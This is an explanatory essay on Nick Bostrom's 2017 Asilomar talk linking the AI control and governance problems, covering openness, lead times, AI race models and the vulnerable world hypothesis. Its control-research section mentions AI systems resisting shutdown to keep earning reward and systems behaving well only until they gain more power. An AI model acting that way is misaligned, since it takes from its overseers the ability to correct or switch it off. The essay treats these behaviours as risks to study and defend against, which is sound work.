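# Nick Bostrom's 2017 Asilomar talk on the AI control problem and the governance problem

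## The talk, its setting and the two problems it connects

On 7 January 2017 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a talk, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, at the Beneficial AI 2017 conference in Asilomar, California. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the extreme risks of powerful technologies, held the conference. The talk was largely about openness, meaning how much AI developers share of what they have and know. Bostrom observed that openness shrinks the gap between the leading developer and its nearest follower. A small gap makes it harder for a few people to keep the benefits of AI to themselves, but it may leave the leader no time to make a very powerful system safe.

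### The two problems

Both problems arise with superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds human ability in practically every field of thought. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper by Bostrom that covers much of the same ground as the talk, defines the control problem as how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. Researchers now usually call this alignment. (The newer field called "AI control" is narrower and covers ways to use a system safely even if its aims are wrong.) The governance problem, which Bostrom calls the political problem in the paper, is how to ensure that the people and institutions empowered by AI use it for the common good.

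Solving one problem does not solve the other. A company might have a superintelligent system that designs medicines. If its engineers have solved the control problem but nobody has solved the governance problem, the system does exactly what the company asks, and the company may ask for a disease to which it alone sells the cure. In another case, good laws bind the company and its directors sincerely want to help patients, but the engineers have got the system's aims slightly wrong. The system then pursues high scores in drug trials by means nobody foresaw, and the directors' good intentions do not protect the patients.

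Bostrom's title begins with "interactions" because the engineers' work on control and the lawyers' and diplomats' work on governance interfere with each other. A governance decision, such as whether laboratories should publish their code, can change how much time the engineers have. If safety turns out to need months of extra work at the end, an arrangement between laboratories that leaves no time for it is a bad one, however fairly it distributes power.

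### The conference and the speaker

Beneficial AI 2017 was the sequel to a conference the institute had held in Puerto Rico two years earlier. The programme, set out in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), began with a two-day workshop for researchers with grants from the institute, followed by the main conference, which lasted two and a half days. Friday was largely about economics, Saturday about human-level AI and superintelligence, and Sunday about law, policy and ethics. The speakers and panellists included the machine-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, Google's Eric Schmidt, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the astronomer Martin Rees and Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped to pay for the event and appeared in it. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI, which was then little more than a year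 old and, as Bostrom remarked in the paper, had made openness part of its brand.

Scott Alexander attended the conference and wrote about it in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). He shared a car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a United Nations chemical weapons inspector. Alexander thought the mixture was partly tactical, because work on AI safety was still faintly disreputable among AI researchers. One speaker told of a postdoc who did such work in secret for fear of his professor, then found that the professor was doing the same. The conference placed an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle of several days on unemployment and autonomous weapons, so respectable scientists could tell their colleagues that they had come for the other topics. Alexander thought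 the conference succeeded in making everyone believe that everyone agreed on the value of safety research, in a way "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

Others at the conference also worried about competition. Alexander wrote that some of the political scientists and lawyers were thinking about AI arms races, in which two teams equally close to superintelligence, with a large prize for the first to reach it, would probably both skip the safety tests. He named no one, because the conference had a policy against reporting who said what, and his account is not evidence of what Bostrom said in his talk. Alexander also wrote that the attendees, mostly Americans and Europeans, realised they had few contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia, whose help any effort to calm a race would need.

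Bostrom's session, "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", took up Saturday afternoon. The organisers asked what outcomes are likely if human-level general AI is developed, and what people can do now to make a good outcome as probable as possible. The programme lists Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, as the first speaker, followed by Bostrom and then Tallinn. Bostrom and Tallinn then joined a panel with Musk, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris. According to Big Think, most of the panellists agreed that superintelligence would come but differed about when. A second panel, which included Amodei and Legg, discussed technical research.

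Bostrom was then a professor at Oxford and director of its Future of Humanity Institute, as well as of a smaller centre for research on AI strategy. His standing among the attendees came mostly from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he compared humanity before an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid growth in machine ability) to small children playing with a bomb. The book became a New York Times bestseller, and Bill Gates recommended it strongly, though some AI experts were critical, as the Financial Times recounted in *Artificial intelligence* (2016). Bostrom was also working on policy. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, first drafted in 2016, he, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn asked what is distinctive about superintelligence for policy, and which considerations deserve extra weight because of it.

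The argument about openness was also familiar to some of the audience. Bostrom's institute had issued an early version of the openness paper as a technical report, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). By August 2016 Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the local organisers at Asilomar, had cited it in *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) as a thorough contribution to a debate that had been running since OpenAI was announced. She reported disagreement about openness both inside and outside the field of AI safety, and thought that many people were right to fear a concentration of the power to create general AI.

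The slides and a video of the talk survive. The organisers posted material only with the speaker's approval. They posted both for Bostrom's talk, but their programme links to neither for Legg's. The video was on YouTube by 2 February, when the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) included it in a sample of the recordings. *Highlights of Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), compiled by an early viewer, listed it first among the most interesting technical talks. No transcript seems to have appeared, so everything attributed here to the talk itself comes from the slides. These often contain only a few words each, and the best guide to the reasoning behind them is the openness paper, whose final version appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in the months after the conference.

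### The opening slides

Bostrom built the first part of the talk on the two questions set for the session. The first question fills a slide by itself. Before answering it he showed five remarks by Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion who had played a match against DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. Go is a board game that had long resisted computers, and AlphaGo had beaten one professional, the European champion Fan Hui, in October 2015. The remarks run in order of time:

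| Date on the slide | Lee's remark, in brief |
| --- | --- |
| October 2015 | Judging by the match against Fan, Lee expects to win "by a near landslide" |
| February 2016 | The program is said to be strong and improving, but Lee is confident of winning "at least this time" |
| 9 March 2016, after the first game | Very surprised, having not expected to lose |
| 10 March 2016, after the second game | "Quite speechless", and in shock |
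| 12 March 2016, after the third game | "I kind of felt powerless" |

The first date is probably the date of Fan's match rather than of the remark, since DeepMind kept the result quiet until late January 2016. Lee's confidence at that stage was reasonable. Fan was a much weaker player, and Go experts had found mistakes in AlphaGo's play against him. Lee was judging the program as it had played in October, and outsiders did not know how much it had improved since then.

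Newspaper reports from that week add detail and suggest that Lee's confidence fell slightly less steadily. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*, he told reporters the day before the match that, after an explanation of the algorithm, he thought the program might have acquired human intuition to some extent, and that he no longer counted on winning five games to nil. After the first defeat he said he had not known AlphaGo could play so perfectly, but according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*, he still thought he had a good chance in the remaining games if he changed his openings. After the second he said he had never felt he was leading, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *The Human Dethroning Continues*. The third game decided the match. GBH's *Going Going Gone* (2016) includes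 the confession of powerlessness that Bostrom used, but also Lee's insistence, which Bostrom left out, that the defeat was his own and "not the defeat of human beings".

The slide's account also ends the day before Lee's only win. On 13 March he won the fourth game with a move that commentators called brilliant, but he then lost the fifth, and the match ended four games to one. AlphaGo's victory was still a milestone reached "a decade earlier than many predicted", as Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's running account of the match.

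The next slide repeats the question about likely outcomes and gives Bostrom's answer in one word, "Superintelligence". A talk he gave two years earlier helps explain this answer. In the passage reproduced in CSER's *Nick Bostrom TED talk*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Bostrom imagines AI slowly advancing over many years to the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a not very bright human, and a few moments later passing the physicist Ed Witten. The differences between people are small on a scale that includes mice, though they look enormous to people, and Bostrom saw no reason why progress should stop within that narrow range. If he is right, AI development will pass through human level, and asking what happens afterwards means asking about superintelligence.

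Lee's five remarks are good evidence that a program can go from beatable to unbeatable in the eyes of one of the best living judges within a few weeks of play, and that such a judge may learn of the change only by losing. But Go has fixed rules and an unambiguous winner, and AlphaGo could practise against itself millions of times. To argue that ability across every field would climb in the same way, Bostrom needed the reasoning about the scale of intelligence as well as the match.

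Bostrom gave three answers to the second question, about what to do now: "solve intelligence", "solve scalable control" and "solve AI governance problem". He did not define "scalable" on the slides, but it most naturally means that control methods must keep working as systems become more capable, since a method that depends on people checking every answer will fail once people can no longer follow the answers.

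It is not obvious why the first task on the slide, building advanced AI, would help its arrival go well. A few years earlier Bostrom had said that the control problem must be solved before "the AI problem", and Reason's *How To Thwart A Robot Apocalypse* reported that he believed AI research should slow dramatically in the meantime. The slide gives no reason for the change of emphasis, if it was one. In the openness paper, Bostrom describes some possible benefits of faster progress. Almost one per cent of the population dies each year, and superintelligence might save many of those people, which matters a good deal to anyone who gives special weight to those now alive. It might also remove other threats to humanity's survival, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war, before one of them strikes. But faster progress leaves less time to work on control. Bostrom thought the balance was uncertain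 for anyone who cares equally about all future generations, and he expected modest increases in openness to have only a modest effect on speed. The three tasks do not appear to be in order of urgency, and nothing on the slide implies that the first should be finished first.

Bostrom showed a list of eleven research topics for scalable control. Some were already established areas of machine learning, such as adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a system. Others, like "foundations of reflective agents", concerned the theory of machines that reason about themselves.

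In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer starts with a goal and rewards the system for behaviour that comes closer to it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and infers what goal would explain it, so a machine might learn human values by watching people, without anyone having to write the values down. But, as Alexander pointed out on Slate Star Codex, people often fail to act on their values. Worse, they may not have the consistent goals that the method assumes, and a system could predict human behaviour very well while arriving at a monstrous idea of human morality.

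Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction. A corrigible system has an incentive to let people switch it off, whereas a system that aims to maximise some reward has, by default, an incentive to stop them, because it can earn no reward once it is off. A system that treats its reward only as evidence about what people want, and knows that it understands this imperfectly, may infer that it has made a mistake when someone tries to switch it off. But the abstract of the University of Cambridge's *'Off-Switch Games' and Corrigibility* notes that researchers disagreed about whether this works in every case.

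The third topic, interpretability, is the attempt to find out why a system does what it does. A neural network's knowledge is stored in numerical connection weights, and nobody can simply read the reason for a decision from them. Alexander reported that DeepMind employed a Go master to help explain AlphaGo's decisions to the people who had programmed it. Being unable to explain a system's decisions matters little in a board game but could be fatal with a superintelligent system, because a system that had learned human values would look the same from outside as one that was only behaving well until it had more power.

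Bostrom put all eleven topics on one slide and then moved on from technical research. The next slide had only the words "the AI governance problem" and three dots. The rest of the talk was about the third task, beginning with what AI developers should share.

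## How openness shortens the lead, and why a short lead may be dangerous

Bostrom began his treatment of governance with a slide listing six things that an AI developer might share:

- safety measures, meaning techniques for keeping a system under control
- values, meaning what the developer is trying to achieve and for whom
- capability, meaning what its systems can do and what it expects them to do soon
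- source code and platforms, meaning the software and the tools for building more of it
- science, meaning the algorithms and ideas behind the software
- training data, environments and benchmarks, meaning the material a system learns from, the simulated worlds it practises in and the tests that measure it

He put capability in brackets and defined none of the six on the slide. The explanations above follow his openness paper.

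A developer can share some of these and withhold others. It could, for example, publish every safety technique it invents but keep its code secret. In the paper, Bostrom treated each kind of openness as a matter of degree, and he thought that even the most open large laboratories of the time fell short of the maximum. A laboratory could go further by leaving webcams and microphones on all day, so that outsiders could listen to research conversations and management meetings and even join in. When he wrote "openness" without specifying a kind, he meant the prompt release of code, algorithms and scientific ideas.

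### Why sharing narrows the gap

Bostrom estimated that the lead might be a couple of years if developers share little and a few months if they share a lot, with a question mark after each figure. With maximal openness, he put the lead at zero. He offered no data or calculation for these numbers on the slide or in the paper, so they are rough guesses.

One developer may be ahead of another because it has better algorithms, code or data, or more computing power. If everybody can use the same algorithms and code, mainly computing power and data still separate them. Bostrom expected this to bring more developers close to the state of the art, so openness would increase the number of followers as well as shorten the lead. Even complete openness would probably leave some gap, because companies would still have different amounts of hardware, and one with ten times as many chips would get more out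 of the same code.

### The case for a close race

Bostrom granted that a close race lowers the risk of monopoly, and lowering that risk was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. In the paper he quoted Musk, who had told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no small set of people could have "AI superpower". Levy also asked whether an open system would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied, as quoted in Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, much as the good majority of people do now. He added that if there were only one AI, far more powerful than anything else, nothing could counteract it if it went wrong.

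Alexander thought that this overlooked the control problem. The founders of OpenAI were worried about who would use a superintelligent system, but he doubted that anyone would be able to use it at all. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her system for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who is already faster because he doesn't test his. If Dr. Good also publishes her results, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on while she is still testing, so the most careless person in the world determines when it is switched on. Alexander conceded that openness would have a real benefit if AI progressed slowly and was easy to control, and much of the disagreement is about whether those conditions will hold.

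Bostrom gave the monopoly argument more weight than Alexander did, but he saw complications in it. If algorithms are free, computing power matters more, and rich people can buy it and governments can to some extent control it. Openness may therefore favour those who are already powerful. Openness also removes an advantage of large research groups, which he illustrated with a toy model in a footnote. Suppose building advanced AI takes *k* key ideas, and a lone researcher has a probability *p* of finding each one in the time available. The researcher finds them all with probability *p*^*k*. A larger group has a higher probability *q* of finding each idea, so it is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed.

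If *p* is 10 per cent, for instance, *q* is about 65 per cent for a group of ten. When development is secret and everyone has to find all five ideas independently, the group is nearly 12,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. When everyone shares the first four ideas and only one is missing, the group is six and a half times as likely to succeed. If the last step towards superintelligence is a clever idea that runs on computers many people already have, openness could therefore make it more likely that a small group captures the future, which is the outcome Musk wanted to prevent.

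Bostrom also noted that the case for a close race is stronger for someone who cares mostly about people now alive. A future civilisation's resources might be so vast that a small share would be almost as good for one person as a large one. Someone with this view should care most about getting some share, which a close race makes more likely.

### Extra work after the system is finished

Bostrom's next slide listed three suppositions, joined by "or" and marked "doom". Any one of them, combined with a short lead, would be enough for doom.

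Safety may require significant extra work after the AI is complete, if engineers cannot build or test part of the control mechanism without the details of the finished system. In the paper, Bostrom gave the example of control work that takes six months once the rest of the AI is fully functional. During those months the leader has to stop making its system smarter. With a lead of 24 months, it finishes the safety work 18 months before anyone else has even an unsafe system. With a lead of three months, a rival completes an unsafe system when the work is half done. With no lead, the rival's unsafe system is ready when the work starts.

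The rival might stop to do the safety work too. But Bostrom pointed out that a large enough pool of competitors will probably contain at least one that goes ahead without adequate safeguards, and will also find it harder to agree to wait. If each follower independently had a one in ten chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one did so would be 10 per cent with one follower, 65 per cent with ten and 88 per cent with twenty. Real developers watch one another, so their decisions would not be independent, but the chance should still rise with the number of followers.

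Nobody knows how much safety work has to wait until the end of development. If engineers can do nearly all of it on earlier, weaker systems, a three-month lead may be plenty.

### Safe systems that run slower

Bostrom also supposed that operating an AI safely might at first make it perform significantly worse. People might have to check each of its plans, for example, or its developer might switch off abilities it did not yet trust. In the paper, Bostrom imagined a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer that accepts this handicap stays in front only if its technology is far enough ahead for the slowed system to match its rivals' unsafe ones.

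Bostrom did not work out how long a lead this would take. If, purely for illustration, AI systems doubled in efficiency every six months, a hundredfold gain would take about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), so the leader would have to be about 40 months ahead. Even the couple of years he guessed for a world with little openness would be too short. The table applies the same assumption to the three leads used above.

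| Lead | If safety takes six more months | Largest slowdown the lead can offset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 months | The safe system is ready 18 months before a rival's unsafe one | 16 times |
| 3 months | It is ready 3 months after | About 1.4 times |
| None | It is ready 6 months after | None |

A lead can be in computing power as well as time. Bostrom mentioned a large coalition with a sizeable advantage in computing power, which could run a slow system on more machines. He also thought the penalty might be temporary, because engineers could later find control methods that slow the system less. If the penalty were permanent, the leader would have to use its time in the lead to bring about enough global coordination to stop anyone from launching faster, less desirable systems.

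### A world that any small group could destroy

The remaining supposition is that the "vulnerable world hypothesis" is true of the world after the transition to advanced AI. If it is, disaster could follow even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. Bostrom defined the hypothesis as the claim that, at some level of technology, offence so strongly dominates defence that any small group of reasonably competent people with access to the technology could destroy the world, whatever anyone else did afterwards. He suggested biotechnology, nanotechnology and a "doomsday device" as candidates, each with a question mark.

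In the paper, Bostrom described a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and could wreck the natural environment, while protection against it remains prohibitively expensive. He expected that if many independent groups could make the organism, one would eventually release it, perhaps by accident, in a war or in a blackmail attempt. Superintelligent AI might invent such things, and openness would give more groups access to that AI.

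The protection he had in mind was a "singleton", a world order with a single coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton need not be a dictatorship, since many people's wishes could shape its decisions, so someone can want a singleton and still oppose rule by a small group. Openness makes both outcomes less likely. Bostrom found the lower chance of rule by a small group attractive, but he wrote that the lower chance of a singleton "might be catastrophic".

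In 2019 Bostrom published a paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis with a different definition, which the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* reproduces. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is roughly the world today, in which states cannot reliably prevent individuals from doing even what almost everyone condemns, and global governance is weak. Another post, *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, gives the paper's threshold for devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts for over a decade.

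The newer definition has a lower threshold than the slide's, which requires the destruction of the world. It is also about what will probably happen, whereas the slide's is about what small groups *could* do. The slide's definition therefore leads to "doom" only with the added assumption that somebody would do it.

*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions that step on the grounds that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe answered this kind of objection in a 2021 essay for Aeon, which Mind Matters (2021) excerpted. They argued that a few people, whom they called the "apocalyptic residual", would use such a weapon out of hatred, revenge or delusion, or in an extortion plot. If one person in ten million were so inclined, there would be about 800 of them among eight billion people. Bostrom and van der Merwe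 concluded that any sufficiently easy tool of mass destruction is virtually certain to devastate civilisation.

The reply is convincing if the tool is easy to use. But if the weapon requires a laboratory and twenty specialists, those 800 people have to find one another and keep a secret, so their rarity again protects everyone else. A superintelligent system available to all might remove that protection by supplying the specialists' skills.

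### What outsiders and rival AIs might add

Some also argue that openness makes AI safer, because outside experts cannot help to make a secret system safe. Bostrom replied that secrecy also stops them from making it more powerful, but he gave reasons to think that openness would help safety more. Developers can fool themselves more easily about their system's safety than about its abilities, because they find out less often when they are wrong about safety, and outsiders are less likely to share their optimism. Outsiders may also have less selfish motives for taking part. Less conscientious newcomers might dilute an exceptionally altruistic laboratory's focus on safety, though Bostrom remarked in a footnote that most groups will probably regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic whether or not they are.

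Bostrom considered this outside help an important benefit, and he wanted developers to find ways of getting it without disclosing too much sensitive information. That is sometimes hard. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that certain kinds of safety research need access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. But once a developer releases the weights publicly, it can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model, and users can remove the safeguards.

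Musk and Altman hoped that many AIs would keep one another in check, but Bostrom was sceptical. He observed that the existence of many competing modern humans did little to help the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them. AIs built from the same open code might all have the same flaw. They might also interact unexpectedly, as much simpler trading programs did in the American stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. If having several AIs does help, a single developer could build them all and make sure they were evenly matched.

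Bostrom did describe a version of the plan that might work. The AIs would have different goals, none would be strong enough to take over alone or in a coalition, and they would compete to serve people as companies do. But companies compete under laws that a state enforces. Bostrom thought that without a state powerful enough to police the AIs, people might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by siding with a strong power.

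Bostrom's worries about a close race apply mainly to openness about code and science. He thought openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided that it did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. Spillover can happen because a technique that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. He also generally welcomed openness about values, since a developer that expects to benefit from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners. Openness about capability had mixed effects. It would help governments and the public prepare, but in a simple race model he had built with two colleagues, such openness made competitors take more risks.

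### Leads in 2026

Researchers can now measure gaps that Bostrom could only guess at. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. It has used the index to compare open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with the best closed ones. For each day from January to late May 2026, its researchers found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to have the higher score. They had estimated a gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

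Epoch AI warned that the method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

AISI found a gap in hacking ability of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives newer estimates of six to seven months for hacking (published in October 2026) and about seven months for visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The gap appears to be closing in AISI's figures but to have widened slightly in Epoch's general index, so there is no clear trend.

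The leading laboratories have moved closer together. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, but the 17 models that led after it, up to June 2026, did so for a median of about seven weeks. These figures are for models, and a company's lead can last longer because its new model sometimes replaces its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in late 2024, then OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98, so the company was in front for more than six months.

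Scores also suggest that the lead is short. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI's best model scored about 159 points, while Google's and Anthropic's best each scored between 156 and 157. The best models gain about 15 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, so Google and Anthropic were two to three months behind, though the margins of error are larger than the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* used a chess-style rating based on people's votes between models' answers. In March, 22 points separated Anthropic in first from OpenAI in fourth, which by the usual formula means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 per cent of the time. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that by August SpaceX's Grok 4.6 was roughly level with OpenAI's model on another index and just behind Anthropic's. The gap between countries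 is wider. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

So laboratories that keep their best models closed are about as close together as Bostrom expected under high openness. His estimate of a couple of years' lead in a world with little openness looks too long, unless the laboratories are less secretive than they seem. Ideas still spread when researchers change jobs, as he noted in the paper, and several companies can afford enormous numbers of chips. A laboratory may also have a longer lead in models it has not released. But on the public evidence, keeping a model closed does not by itself give a laboratory six months for extra safety work.

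Open weights are only one kind of openness, and Bostrom did not list them separately among his six. Someone who downloads a model can run and modify it but does not necessarily learn how to train the next one, because the developer may keep its data and methods secret. The gap between open and closed models therefore does not measure how much openness shortens a lead. It is more relevant to the vulnerable world hypothesis, because it is roughly how long a new capability takes to become available to anyone.

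AISI treats this interval as preparation time for people who defend computer systems, and some of them have used it. Anthropic let partner organisations find and repair software flaws with its Claude Mythos Preview model before the public could use it. In June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than three and a half times the monthly record from before the model's release. By October attackers could have had similar help from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. Researchers at Epoch AI tested it on six Firefox releases and found that it could turn published security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

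## What models, an experiment and recent cases show about racing and safety

A lead of a few months is dangerous only if developers respond to it by taking fewer precautions. Several years before the talk, Bostrom had worked out why they might. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first powerful AI in which every team can go faster by being less careful. Its simple model quantifies the value of a lead.

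### The 2013 race model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build AI. Each team has a capability *c*, its skill at building AI, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Going from complete safety to no precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so a lead of 0.5 is half of what a rival could gain by doing so.

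A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes the disaster. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Teams do not care who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, the second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which is then roughly its probability of success. If the second team stays behind, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader succeeds, for an average payoff of *s*(1 − *e*). The two options are equally good when *s* = Δ/*e*, so the leader can be that safe without giving the second team a reason to overtake. If Δ/*e* is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe.

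At enmity 1, then, a leader that is 0.5 ahead runs a 50 per cent risk of disaster. The risk is 90 per cent with a lead of 0.1 and 100 per cent with no lead. Two equal teams make disaster certain, though neither wants it, because at enmity 1 each prefers even a tiny chance of succeeding itself to a rival's safe success. They therefore keep cutting precautions to get ahead of each other until none are left.

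The teams' capabilities are random, so the size of the lead is too. With µ = 1, the lead averages a third of a point for two teams and a sixth of a point for five, which makes the average risk 67 per cent and 83 per cent respectively. Halving enmity cuts the average risk for two teams to 42 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to four cases.

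| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that does not know where it stands cannot tell whether skipping a precaution would win it the race, so it has less reason to skip one. Armstrong and colleagues admitted that it may seem strange for a team not to know its own capability, but they thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies can now compare their models on dozens of benchmarks, so the assumption is less true today.

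For today's companies, comparing the last two columns is more useful. Publishing capabilities raises the risk in the bottom row, lowers it when enmity is 0.5 and makes no difference in the other two cases. Bostrom later remarked that openness about capability leads competitors to take more risks. This is right if the alternative is that no company knows any company's capability, even its own, but not always if each company would otherwise know only its own.

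### Reading openness into the model

Armstrong and colleagues did not set out to model openness, so applying their results to it is a matter of interpretation. The most natural reading is that sharing code and ideas makes the teams' capabilities more alike, which amounts to a lower µ, and brings in more teams. Both changes shorten the lead. If µ falls from 1 to 0.25, the risk for two teams at enmity 1 rises from 67 to 92 per cent. (Armstrong and colleagues themselves thought of µ as a fact about the technology, which policy could do little to change.)

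They also listed "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to build trust and reduce enmity, which would lower the risk. When capabilities are public and the number of teams is fixed, the risk depends only on the ratio of µ to *e*. If openness halves both, the risk for two teams stays at 67 per cent. Whether openness raises the risk therefore depends on whether it evens out the teams' abilities more than it softens their rivalry, and there is no obvious way to measure its effect on rivalry.

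Enmity is probably higher between governments than between companies, and some of it may rest on a mistake. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that many people in the United States believe their country is in an AI race with China, but they judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, better information about China's intentions could reduce the danger without shortening anyone's lead.

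### What later models change

In the 2013 model, each team makes one decision and one team wins, whereas real companies release one AI system after another, watch their rivals and can change course. The model also leaves out the harm of delay, since people who might have been cured die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper that considers only the interests of people now alive, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. For many of the settings it covers, the best plan is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly. That makes a lead more valuable, because a close rival could overtake the leader during the pause.

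In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms can advance. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits.

If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, permanent racing is no longer stable, because the leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In between, racing and keeping to the threshold are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival races on earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced. With the same settings, two level firms would each earn about 16 per cent more if both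 kept to the threshold than if both raced, but they could still be stuck racing.

So two evenly matched competitors can avoid disaster if each can see what the other is doing and respond. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose progress stays hidden until they deploy a model. A firm can then speed up in secret and be well ahead by the time its rival notices. In much of the middle range, restraint lasts only if the rival would notice soon enough.

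Information about rivals makes the race safer in this model, whereas it made the race more dangerous in the 2013 model. In the older model, a team that learns about a rival learns only how many precautions it has to drop, because nobody can react afterwards. In the newer one, a firm that expects its rival to notice and retaliate has a reason not to speed up. The assumption that rivals can react is closer to how AI companies behave now, but the older assumption might still fit the last step before superintelligence, if nobody could catch up with whoever took it first.

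*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes openness in its model of racing AI laboratories. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. With Gan's main settings, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that this race has a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from a published scenario. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the laboratories would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 per cent. When Gan starts from 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers the chance to about 4 per cent.

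In Gan's model, if all laboratories immediately publish their findings about capability, they slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to, because none can get ahead by hurrying. This nearly reverses the 2013 result, in which the worst case is when no team has a lead. The results differ because a team in the older model can always get ahead by dropping precautions, whereas in Gan's ideal case rivals immediately share whatever a laboratory gains. Gan does not expect real openness to work this well, since companies publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals read what they publish. Bostrom's worry therefore applies best to partial openness, which brings competitors level but still lets one pull ahead.

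Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the prospect of a huge disaster would not frighten every company into waiting. If a company expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway, it faces the same disaster whether it waits or not, so the disaster doesn't affect its decision. Making the disaster worse then lowers the value of deploying for everyone without making anyone less likely to deploy. Tan calls the conditions under which competitors deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, similarly find, by different reasoning, that above a certain market size, firms race even though success has a negative expected value. They also find that splitting the industry's resources among more firms makes matters worse because it shifts those resources from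 safety to speed.

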